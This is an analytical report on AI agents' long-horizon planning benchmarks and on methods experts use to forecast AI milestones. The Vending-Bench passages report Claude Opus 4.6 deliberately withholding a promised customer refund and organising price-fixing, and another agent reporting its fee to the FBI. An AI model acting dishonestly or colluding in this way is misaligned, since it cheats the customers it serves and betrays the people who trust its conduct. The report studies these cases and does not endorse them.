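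When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects. Poor quality was the most common reason for failure, affecting about 46% of the failed projects, and about 36% were incomplete. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

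These results help show which time horizon is a better guide to other kinds of work. Extending the October curve for OpenAI's researchers to 11.5-hour tasks predicts a success rate of about 25%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 21%. A 50% horizon of 40 hours, with a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's, would predict a success rate of about two thirds. The close match with OpenAI's data is partly luck, because the index covers many fields besides software and its projects vary greatly in length. Even so, the match suggests that the low success rates at OpenAI aren't just due to researchers delegating impossible tasks, since people had completed every project in the index.

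Fable 5.2's score also shows how quickly such a gap can narrow. It was nearly double the score of models that had been among the best a few weeks earlier, on work that no program can grade. This supports the idea that Anthropic's agents may do better at some kinds of work than OpenAI's data suggest.

The index tests only part of long-horizon planning. A freelancer's client has already decided what to make and usually explains it in the brief. The client also judges the result as soon as it arrives, without waiting to see whether, for example, a new logo brings in customers.

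### Running a business for months

A small business is a better test of planning, because today's orders and prices affect how much money is left months later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine in place. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Each of these jobs is easy, so the test mainly measures whether the agent can keep doing them sensibly.

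Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. A person who tried the simulation once ended with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had at least one run that went badly wrong. Typically the agent misread a delivery date, tried to stock the machine with goods that hadn't arrived, and then drew a wild conclusion from the failure. One agent decided that the business had closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The agents rarely recovered from such episodes.

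Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. It simulates a year of business, including suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. These models could keep a business going for a year, which their predecessors often couldn't, but they missed most of the available profit. Several generations of models have appeared since then and have very likely narrowed the gap.

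Some of Opus 4.6's profit came from dishonesty. Andon Labs found that it promised a customer a refund and deliberately didn't send it. In a version with competing machines, it also organised price-fixing. These tactics show some skill at predicting how actions affect profit. They might work less well in a real town, where customers talk to each other and price-fixing is illegal.

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tested agents in real shops. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It could find suppliers and responded well to unusual requests, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a metal cube, Claude bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss.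 Customers also talked it into discounts. When one customer questioned this, Claude announced it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

That last failure is the most relevant to long-horizon planning. Claude understood the problem and chose a sensible policy, but it didn't keep to the policy once new customers began asking for discounts. On a test of reasoning, it would have earned credit for understanding the problem and choosing the policy.

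In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer versions of Claude ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to better tools and fixed procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less, partly because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. The models, tools and procedures all changed, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

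Customers could still manipulate the agent. It nearly agreed to a contract to buy onions at a fixed price on a future date, which has been illegal in the United States since 1958. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar shop in their newsroom, they persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock, including a games console, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Few real shops have customers who try this hard to bankrupt them, but people will try to get money from any agent that controls it. METR's June report also found that agents were weak at dealing with adversaries.

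### Where long runs go wrong

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic study of why agents fail at long tasks. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. A task doesn't become longer because an agent attempts the same step fifty times.

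The researchers lengthened tasks by either inserting extra steps that the agent couldn't skip or joining several tasks into one. They then collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The effect of length varied greatly. A robot might reliably move one coloured cube but always fail when the task had three steps, while agents on websites could handle many more steps.

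Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types. The examples here apply them to the shop:

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The agent misses a change in its surroundings | It sells goods from a delivery that never arrived |
| Instruction | It misunderstands a request or follows only part of it | Told to discount everything except drinks, it discounts everything |
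| False assumption | It acts on a belief that it hasn't checked | It assumes that a supplier still charges last year's price |
| Planning error | It chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order | It cancels one supplier before another has agreed to deliver |
| History error accumulation | An early mistake spoils later steps | A wrong stock count leads to a wrong order and then to a wrong price |
| Memory limitation | It can't store or find information that it needs | It can't find the terms that it agreed with a supplier in spring |
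| Catastrophic forgetting | It stops following a rule that it was given | It ignores its spending limit after keeping to it for months |

One failed run can involve several types of failure, and the combination may suggest a remedy. If an agent plans badly because it has forgotten its spending limit, more examples of good plans won't help much, but requiring it to check a list of limits before each purchase might. The procedures in Anthropic's shops worked roughly this way.

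As tasks became longer, most failures were planning errors or memory failures such as catastrophic forgetting. An AI system sorted the failures by type, since people can't read thousands of long records. The researchers compared its labels with those of experts on 40 runs. Its agreement with the experts was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while two experts' agreement with each other was 0.61. The boundaries between the types are therefore somewhat blurred, and small differences in their frequency mean little.

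*Vending-Bench* seems to contradict the finding about memory. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent broke down and when its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) filled up, and they concluded that memory limits weren't the cause. The two results are compatible if agents can lose track of a rule that is still in their context window. In that case, a larger context window would help less than making the agent reread the rule when it matters.

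Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't be enough, and that developers also need better methods for planning, memory and control during a task. Their data can't establish that larger models won't be enough, because they tested models from a single period, and counting those models' failures doesn't show which failures larger models would avoid. Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index suggests that newer models avoid many of these failures, though developers had probably improved both the models and the software around them.

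## How do forecasters turn evidence into dates?

Forecasters usually date an AI milestone by picking something they can measure, estimating how fast it is growing, and deciding what level it must reach. Some ask experts for the date instead. Either way, somebody has to judge how performance on the tasks researchers can measure, mostly software work, relates to planning in the wider world. Little evidence supports that judgement, even when the calculations are careful.

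### Extending the trend in task length

The simplest method assumes that time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate. In that case

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. An agent with a 40-hour horizon, for example, needs three doublings to reach 320 hours.

Suppose the target is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, and the starting date is November 2026. The horizon has to grow 50-fold if it starts at 40 hours, roughly where leading models stood on METR's tests, and 10,000-fold if it starts at 12 minutes, roughly the workplace horizon that OpenAI's data imply.

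| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (50% success, METR's tests) | 5.6 | 20 months: mid-2028 | 40 months: early 2030 |
| 12 minutes (80% success, work at OpenAI) | 13.3 | 48 months: late 2030 | 93 months: mid-2034 |

The two rows use different success rates, so their dates are for different achievements. The date in the first row is for an agent that fails at half of all year-long tasks.

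The starting point affects the date most in this table. Starting from 12 minutes instead of 40 hours adds 28 months at the faster doubling time and 54 at the slower one. Switching to the slower doubling time adds 19 months when starting from 40 hours and 45 when starting from 12 minutes. Most of the starting point's effect comes from moving from tests to office work. METR's results imply an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours on its own tests, so the stricter success rate accounts for only two or three of the 7.6 extra doublings.

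The second row also assumes that the horizon at work doubles as fast as the horizon on tests, and this assumption could matter even more. OpenAI's figures imply that its 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. At that pace, it would reach 2,000 hours in the early 2050s. The 50% horizon in the same data doubled about every five months and would reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2030. We can't tell which pace is the better guide from two rough estimates seven months apart, but the gap between the dates shows how much the forecast depends on whether reliability at real work is improving as fast as test results.

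Forecasters must also choose which part of the trend to extend, since horizons have grown faster in recent years. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, calculated that the long-run trend would take the 50% horizon to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already made her forecasts for software look much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

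For long-horizon planning, this method assumes that an agent able to do a year's software work could also carry out a year-long plan in another field. But task length doesn't include time spent waiting for results, and some long tasks need little planning. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* points out that a lot of software consists of many separate jobs, which an agent can work through one piece at a time. That approach works less well when the task depends on clever ideas or on understanding a complicated whole, as a year's business strategy usually does.

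### The AI Futures Model

A forecast that extends a steady trend leaves out anything that might change the pace of progress. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow it, and AI could quicken it by speeding up the research that improves AI. The AI Futures Project includes both possibilities in the model it describes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

The model measures AI progress by effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training a leading model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a company triples its computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises ninefold. The original version of the model works as follows:

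1. The forecaster estimates what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and extends METR's trend to find how much effective compute would produce it.
2. The model projects how much computing power and how many researchers the leading company will have each year.
3. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the coding. Researchers can then carry out experiments sooner and find better methods faster, which raises effective compute further.
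4. Once AI does all the coding, further gains depend more on its research taste. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it has become a Superhuman AI Researcher.

The feedback in the third step is limited because experiments need computing power as well as code. A company with unlimited free programmers would still have to wait for its chips to run the experiments.

A computer runs the model many times, drawing each uncertain number from a range the forecasters find plausible. If 30% of the runs reach a milestone by a certain year, the model's estimate is a 30% chance of reaching it by then. The forecasters then adjust the result using their own judgement. In December 2025 Eli Lifland put his median date for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

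Forecast dates depend heavily on the assumption that doublings get easier as horizons grow. The group thinks they should, because it expects AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of every length, and such an AI would have no finite time horizon. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 13.3 doublings from 12 minutes to 2,000 hours would take 27 months instead of 48, and the horizon would be infinite after 36 months. Thomas Kwa notes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this assumption alone in the AI Futures Model can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

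### Why its authors looked beyond time horizons

Lifland and colleagues came to see this sensitivity as a serious weakness of their model. In their August 2026 update, they also said that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their own estimates had changed considerably. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

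The group therefore added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group tracks the uplift minus 1. In a simple version with Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift is 2 today, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

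5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months,

which runs from August 2026 to May 2028.

The uplift required for an Automated Coder matters less here, because using the full model's median requirement of 32 would add less than four months to the wait. But present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, while Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 makes the wait 44 months, and starting from 4 makes it 13.

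Both measurements are probably biased. METR believes its figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to time their work on any one task. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues argue that the growth rate of the employees' answers, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, would still be informative if the exaggeration were steady.

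The other addition is revenue, which outsiders can measure much more easily. At the leading AI company, annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Businesses may also pay for agents to do routine work long before they would trust those agents with next year's strategy.

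Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three approaches gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the numbers for each approach. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The approaches also share most of the model, so a mistake in how it represents the feedback from automation would affect all three.

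In November, new evidence showed that something in the model was wrong. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given an effect that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then forecast dates using only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate, and these runs reached the milestones much sooner. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the forecast dates moved somewhat later.

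Discarding runs that don't match the evidence is a reasonable way to update a model, but it works only if the remaining runs match for the right reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried several explanations for the model's error and didn't reach a firm conclusion. The estimate that the runs had to match was also imprecise, because METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

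The AI Futures Model is much less informative about planning outside AI research. It describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. A good researcher needs to foresee what an experiment will show, but the model doesn't test whether that skill would carry over to a shop owner's decisions about next Christmas.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and didn't rely on time horizons. His has 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model on which he based it. It forecasts f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, using two equations:

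S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

In the first equation, S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it is improving. L is the amount of human research labour and C is computing power, while α and ζ set how much each contributes. Improvements get harder to find as S rises, and β sets how quickly.

The term L / (1 − f) contains the feedback. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour if AI does half the tasks, and 100 times as much if it does 99% of them.

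The second equation turns effective compute, C × S, into automation. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it, and v determines how steep the curve is.

Kwa assumes that in early 2026 software efficiency was rising fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. His range for v implies that raising automation from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. If growth stayed at 13-fold a year, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, depending on v. In the full model, automation speeds up growth, but computing power grows more slowly after 2029. The median date for 99% automation in that model is in 2032. In Kwa's tests, only v and β had a large effect on the date.

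Kwa assumed that AI never automates everything, that people's remaining tasks always hold up the work, and that capabilities don't accelerate unless the inputs do. These assumptions tend to delay the date. The model still forecasts near-complete automation in the early 2030s, which is some evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the finer details of the AI Futures Model. That evidence is limited because the two models share their basic structure. According to METR's note, Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the work, and most of the numbers are educated guesses. He couldn't test the model on earlier years because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

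The model has no separate term for research taste. Kwa regards the early stages of research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and leaves out the later stages. He therefore assumes that planning improves along with everything else. The weaker results on judgement from METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI later in 2026 make this doubtful. If planning is among the last tasks that AI can do, AI could reach 99% automation before it can plan well, because planning could be part of the remaining 1%.

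### Asking experts

Survey respondents can weigh whatever evidence they like, so forecasters who use surveys don't have to choose a measure of progress. The best-known surveys are by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The group asked some respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It asked others for the chance that the milestone would happen within a given number of years. The two questions should produce the same forecast, but the second tends to produce later dates.

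The choice of milestone made a much bigger difference. Some researchers were asked about high-level machine intelligence, which concerns tasks, and their median date was 2047. Others were asked about full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to occupations, and their median date was 2116. Both questions were about what would be technically possible, not what companies would adopt.

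Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and beliefs about technology can't explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. One likely explanation is that people picture different things. "Task" suggests something short and well defined, like translating a page, while "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a head teacher, with years of responsibility and decisions that depend on one another. AI Impacts also asked about particular jobs before asking about all of them, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. If so, many respondents leave long-horizon planning out of their answers unless the question reminds them of it.

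To combine the answers, AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's probabilities, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This method can give an unstable date when experts disagree strongly. Suppose half the respondents were certain the milestone would arrive before 2035 and the other half were certain it would arrive after 2100. The averaged curve would stay at 50% for 65 years, and a few changed answers could move the forecast date by decades. Using the median person's date instead gives less weight to extreme answers but hides the split between the two camps.

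*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives another reason for caution: most of these experts don't seem to have thought much about forecasting. Structured elicitation is meant to address this. The organisers define each milestone precisely enough for somebody to judge later whether it has happened, and ask for reasons as well as numbers. They may then show participants one another's arguments and let them revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this method with both specialists and superforecasters, and includes questions about events a year or two away so that it can check who has been accurate. Discussion doesn't always bring agreement. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups on the risk of human extinction from AI.

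Survey organisers can collect dates without a formula that connects task length to causal planning, because they leave that connection to each respondent. Unless the organisers ask for reasons, nobody can tell whether respondents considered it.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI risk used a method that makes such connections explicit. He divided his forecast into steps, estimated the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them:

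| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until people permanently lose nearly all power | 40% | 5% |
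| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Only the first step concerns when the technology will arrive, and Carlsmith estimated it by judgement. The method gives the probability that something happens by a fixed year, so a forecaster who wants a date has to repeat it for other years until the overall probability reaches 50%.

We can use the same method for long-horizon planning. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that agents will do year-long software tasks by 2030, a 50% chance that they will then do so reliably, and a 50% chance that the ability will then extend to decisions outside software. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of all three. The numbers are invented, but writing down estimates for each step shows where forecasters disagree. For example, someone who trusts METR's trend completely could still give the last step a low probability.

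The method has a known bias towards low totals, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People often forget how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. If agents complete year-long software projects by 2030, progress will have been fast, so reliability will probably have improved too. A forecaster who therefore raises both of the later probabilities to 80% gets a total of 51%. Dividing a forecast into more steps makes the bias worse, because a little unnecessary doubt at each step adds up. A list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same result. For example, an AI could learn to plan from business simulations without first mastering year-long software tasks.

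### Biological anchors

Before anyone could measure time horizons, forecasters often used the human brain as a guide. The most influential example was Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the main steps. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain does, then how much computing power it would take to train a neural network of that size. She adjusted the figure for expected improvements in training methods and estimated when somebody could afford that much computing power.

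Because nobody knew which comparison with biology was right, she used several and averaged them, weighting each by how plausible she found it. The largest estimate was 10⁴⁵ calculations, roughly as many as all nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the Bio Anchors report's late central date, in the 2050s, mainly to its estimate of how quickly training methods would improve. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she assumed effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Cotra had said she spent less time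 on training methods than on any other main part of the model.

Critics also questioned the method. Yudkowsky didn't trust the comparisons with biology and expected new kinds of AI to make them irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs is the hard part, and that Kokotajlo's later forecasts replaced Cotra's estimates with his own. This objection is fair, and it also applies to the newer models, which use a time horizon or a level of uplift instead of the brain but still require someone to guess what level is enough.

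Of these methods, biological anchors dealt most directly with long-horizon planning. Cotra included a term for how long a system has to act before it can tell whether it did well, and the computation needed for training rose in proportion to it. A system that gets feedback after a year instead of a second would need about 30 million times as much computation. That would add more than 13 years to the forecast at the growth rate she assumed, or about 7 at the rate that actually occurred. The calculation assumes that a system has to learn long-range planning from long-range experience. Language models may avoid much of that computation by learning from what people have written about their own plans.

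Alexander doubts that human-level AI needs a planning horizon of years, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces. He points out that employees who stay at an AI company for less than a year can still do valuable work. But somebody has to decide how to divide a project and whether the pieces will add up to something worthwhile years later.

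## What dates do experts give, and how accurate have they been?

Published dates for the milestones closest to long-range planning run from 2027 to 2116. The dates differ partly because the milestones do, but forecasts of nearly the same milestone still differ by more than twenty years. Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, where anyone can check the result. That record is much weaker evidence of how accurate their forecasts about planning will be.

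### Forecasts for systems that plan

Carlsmith's forecast is the most relevant here, because an APS system has to plan using a model of what its actions would cause. In April 2021 he gave a 65% chance that building such systems would become possible and affordable before 2070. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but anything under about 10% seemed "weirdly confident" to him. His median date is therefore before 2070, but the forecast doesn't show how much earlier.

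Eleven reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave a clear probability for the same premise. Their answers ranged from 10% to 90%, with a median of 65%, the same as his own. A probability for 2070 can be a poor guide to timing. Kokotajlo gave 77%, not far above Carlsmith, but his median date was 2030. That implies a 50% chance by 2030 and only a further 27% chance over the next forty years, which makes sense for someone who thinks that current methods will either succeed soon or get stuck.

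Good Judgment later asked its superforecasters about the premise, as Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* They answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Their combined probability was 80% for APS systems by 2070, but only 40% for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the same year. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly everything people can do with their minds.

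Carlsmith points out that both estimates can be right because the milestones differ, but he isn't sure the difference justifies such a large gap. If every AGI would also be an APS system, the superforecasters' estimates imply a roughly 40% chance that in 2070 people would be able to build APS systems, which can plan strategically, but not AGI. Even the narrower definition was open to interpretation. One forecaster gave separate probabilities for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them.

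These forecasts are old for this field. Part of the APS definition already looks close to satisfied, since Carlsmith lists scientific research among the tasks that confer power and Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the doubt in late 2026 is about planning outside mathematics and software. Carlsmith also hesitates to defer to superforecasters on questions this distant, because their record there is less proven.

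### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

From 2016 to 2022, surveys of AI researchers produced almost the same date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2058 in a 2016 survey and by 2060 in a 2019 one. Another survey, in 2022, also produced 2060. Fourteen months later, in October 2023, the date fell to 2047 in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

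ChatGPT's release in the meantime probably explains much of the change. The sample had also changed, as AI Impacts drew respondents from six leading conferences and journals instead of two and received about four times as many answers.

The dates given before 2022 were also quite uncertain, although they looked stable. People who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their joint date 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 had already put the date between 2040 and 2050, about where researchers put it a decade later.

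The date for full automation of labour moved earlier by more, from 2164 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this later date partly to the time companies would need to adopt the machines, although the survey didn't ask about adoption. The same review puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s, well before the researchers' dates.

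A newer panel gave dates similar to the researchers'. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This milestone requires long-range planning, because the occupations include running companies. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

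Both answers assume that the milestone arrives this century, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be. Someone who sees a 20% chance that it won't arrive by 2100, and who gives a median date of 2050 assuming it will, sees only a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050. Without the assumption, that person's median date would be later than 2050.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

The AI Futures Project has the shortest timelines of any group discussed here. In November 2026, all of its forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change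 the main conclusions.

They arrived at 2027 by several routes:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's effect on research for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
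| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume that automation won't speed up progress further, so if it does, they may well give dates that are too late. But much of the evidence comes from one company. METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic influenced the forecasters more than anything else, and if it is too high, several of these dates are too early.

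The group's dates have also moved a lot. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, depicted full automation of coding at the start of 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the coding milestone was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median had moved to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, would arrive before 2029, and by November he thought it would likely arrive in 2027. A date that can move by a year in three months could easily move again, even though good forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes.

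OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies may announce such targets for commercial reasons, but OpenAI says it met its previous one, which was to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, and OpenAI estimated in October that its agents completed only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

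OpenAI's automated researcher, planned for 2028, is also supposed to work under human supervision. OpenAI could therefore meet its target on time even if people are still making the long-range plans, as they were in September 2026.

A forecast from MIT covers more occupations but much simpler work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, leading models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

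The forecast is for separate tasks done to a standard of "minimally sufficient quality", so it could be right for 2030 even if AI were still unreliable at long plans. In a plan of 20 dependent steps, a system that succeeds at each step 97% of the time completes all of them about 54% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 88% of the time completes them all about 8% of the time, unless it can correct its mistakes. But Mertens and colleagues also found that AI had improved steadily across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If planning follows the same pattern, people will notice progress before AI can plan far ahead.

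### The case for later dates

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the idea that larger language models will lead to general intelligence, thinks forecasters read too much into time horizons. In spring 2026, METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at around 16 hours, and many people online reacted with alarm. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart's horizons are based on only 50% success and cover only software. He added that an engineer's real job may include overseeing projects for months or years.

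He also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and programs that check answers. These work best in programming and mathematics, so he expects less progress where nobody can formally verify the result. The weaker results on judgement from METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI fit this well. The Remote Labor Index fits it less well, because people judge its projects and the best score still rose steeply in about a year.

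Marcus also argues that exponential growth rarely lasts. A baby that doubles its weight in four months doesn't weigh a trillion pounds by college, and AI might similarly run short of energy or chips. He thinks reliable reasoning with world models may also be beyond current approaches. The baby comparison is a good answer to people who extend the trend without limit, but a forecast for long-range planning doesn't need to extend it that far. METR's horizon has doubled about 16 times since GPT-2, and fewer than six more doublings would take it from a working week to a working year. Marcus needs a reason for the growth to stop before then. The shortages he mentions could stop it, but he doesn't say when they would happen.

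He did make one prediction that others can check: Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November. Because it is a later model, its score doesn't refute his prediction, but it shows that a low score in spring would have been a poor guide to scores in the autumn.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticize the measure itself in an earlier essay, *The latest AI scaling graph*. They argue that one could choose a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that takes 20 minutes, with GPT-4 getting half of each right. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then be an artifact of the tasks METR chose. They also ask what length to assign to songwriting, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and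 off for about five years.

This is a fair criticism of any single horizon, and METR largely accepts it. It is a weaker criticism of the trend, because Nguyen and Fithian found nearly the same ranking of systems without using human times. The essay's most important point for planning is that the chart can't show when AI will be able to answer any specific question, such as what a shop should charge next December.

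The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premises of the short forecasts more completely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they contrast their view with *AI 2027* and explain why they find it hard to identify a middle ground between the two. They don't use "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They also warn that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a run of impressive models wouldn't refute the view, which makes it harder to test with benchmark scores.

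### Different milestones and different opinions

The superforecasters' probabilities for 2070 differed by 40 percentage points between two milestones, and because the same people forecast both, the difference must come from the milestones. AI Impacts put its two questions to different people in the same survey and got dates 69 years apart. The gap between forecasts of "2027" and "2116" therefore mostly reflects different definitions.

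The AI Futures Project's forecasters give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are around 2050. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are earlier even though its performance standard is stricter, since the AI has to beat top experts and not just 90th-percentile professionals.

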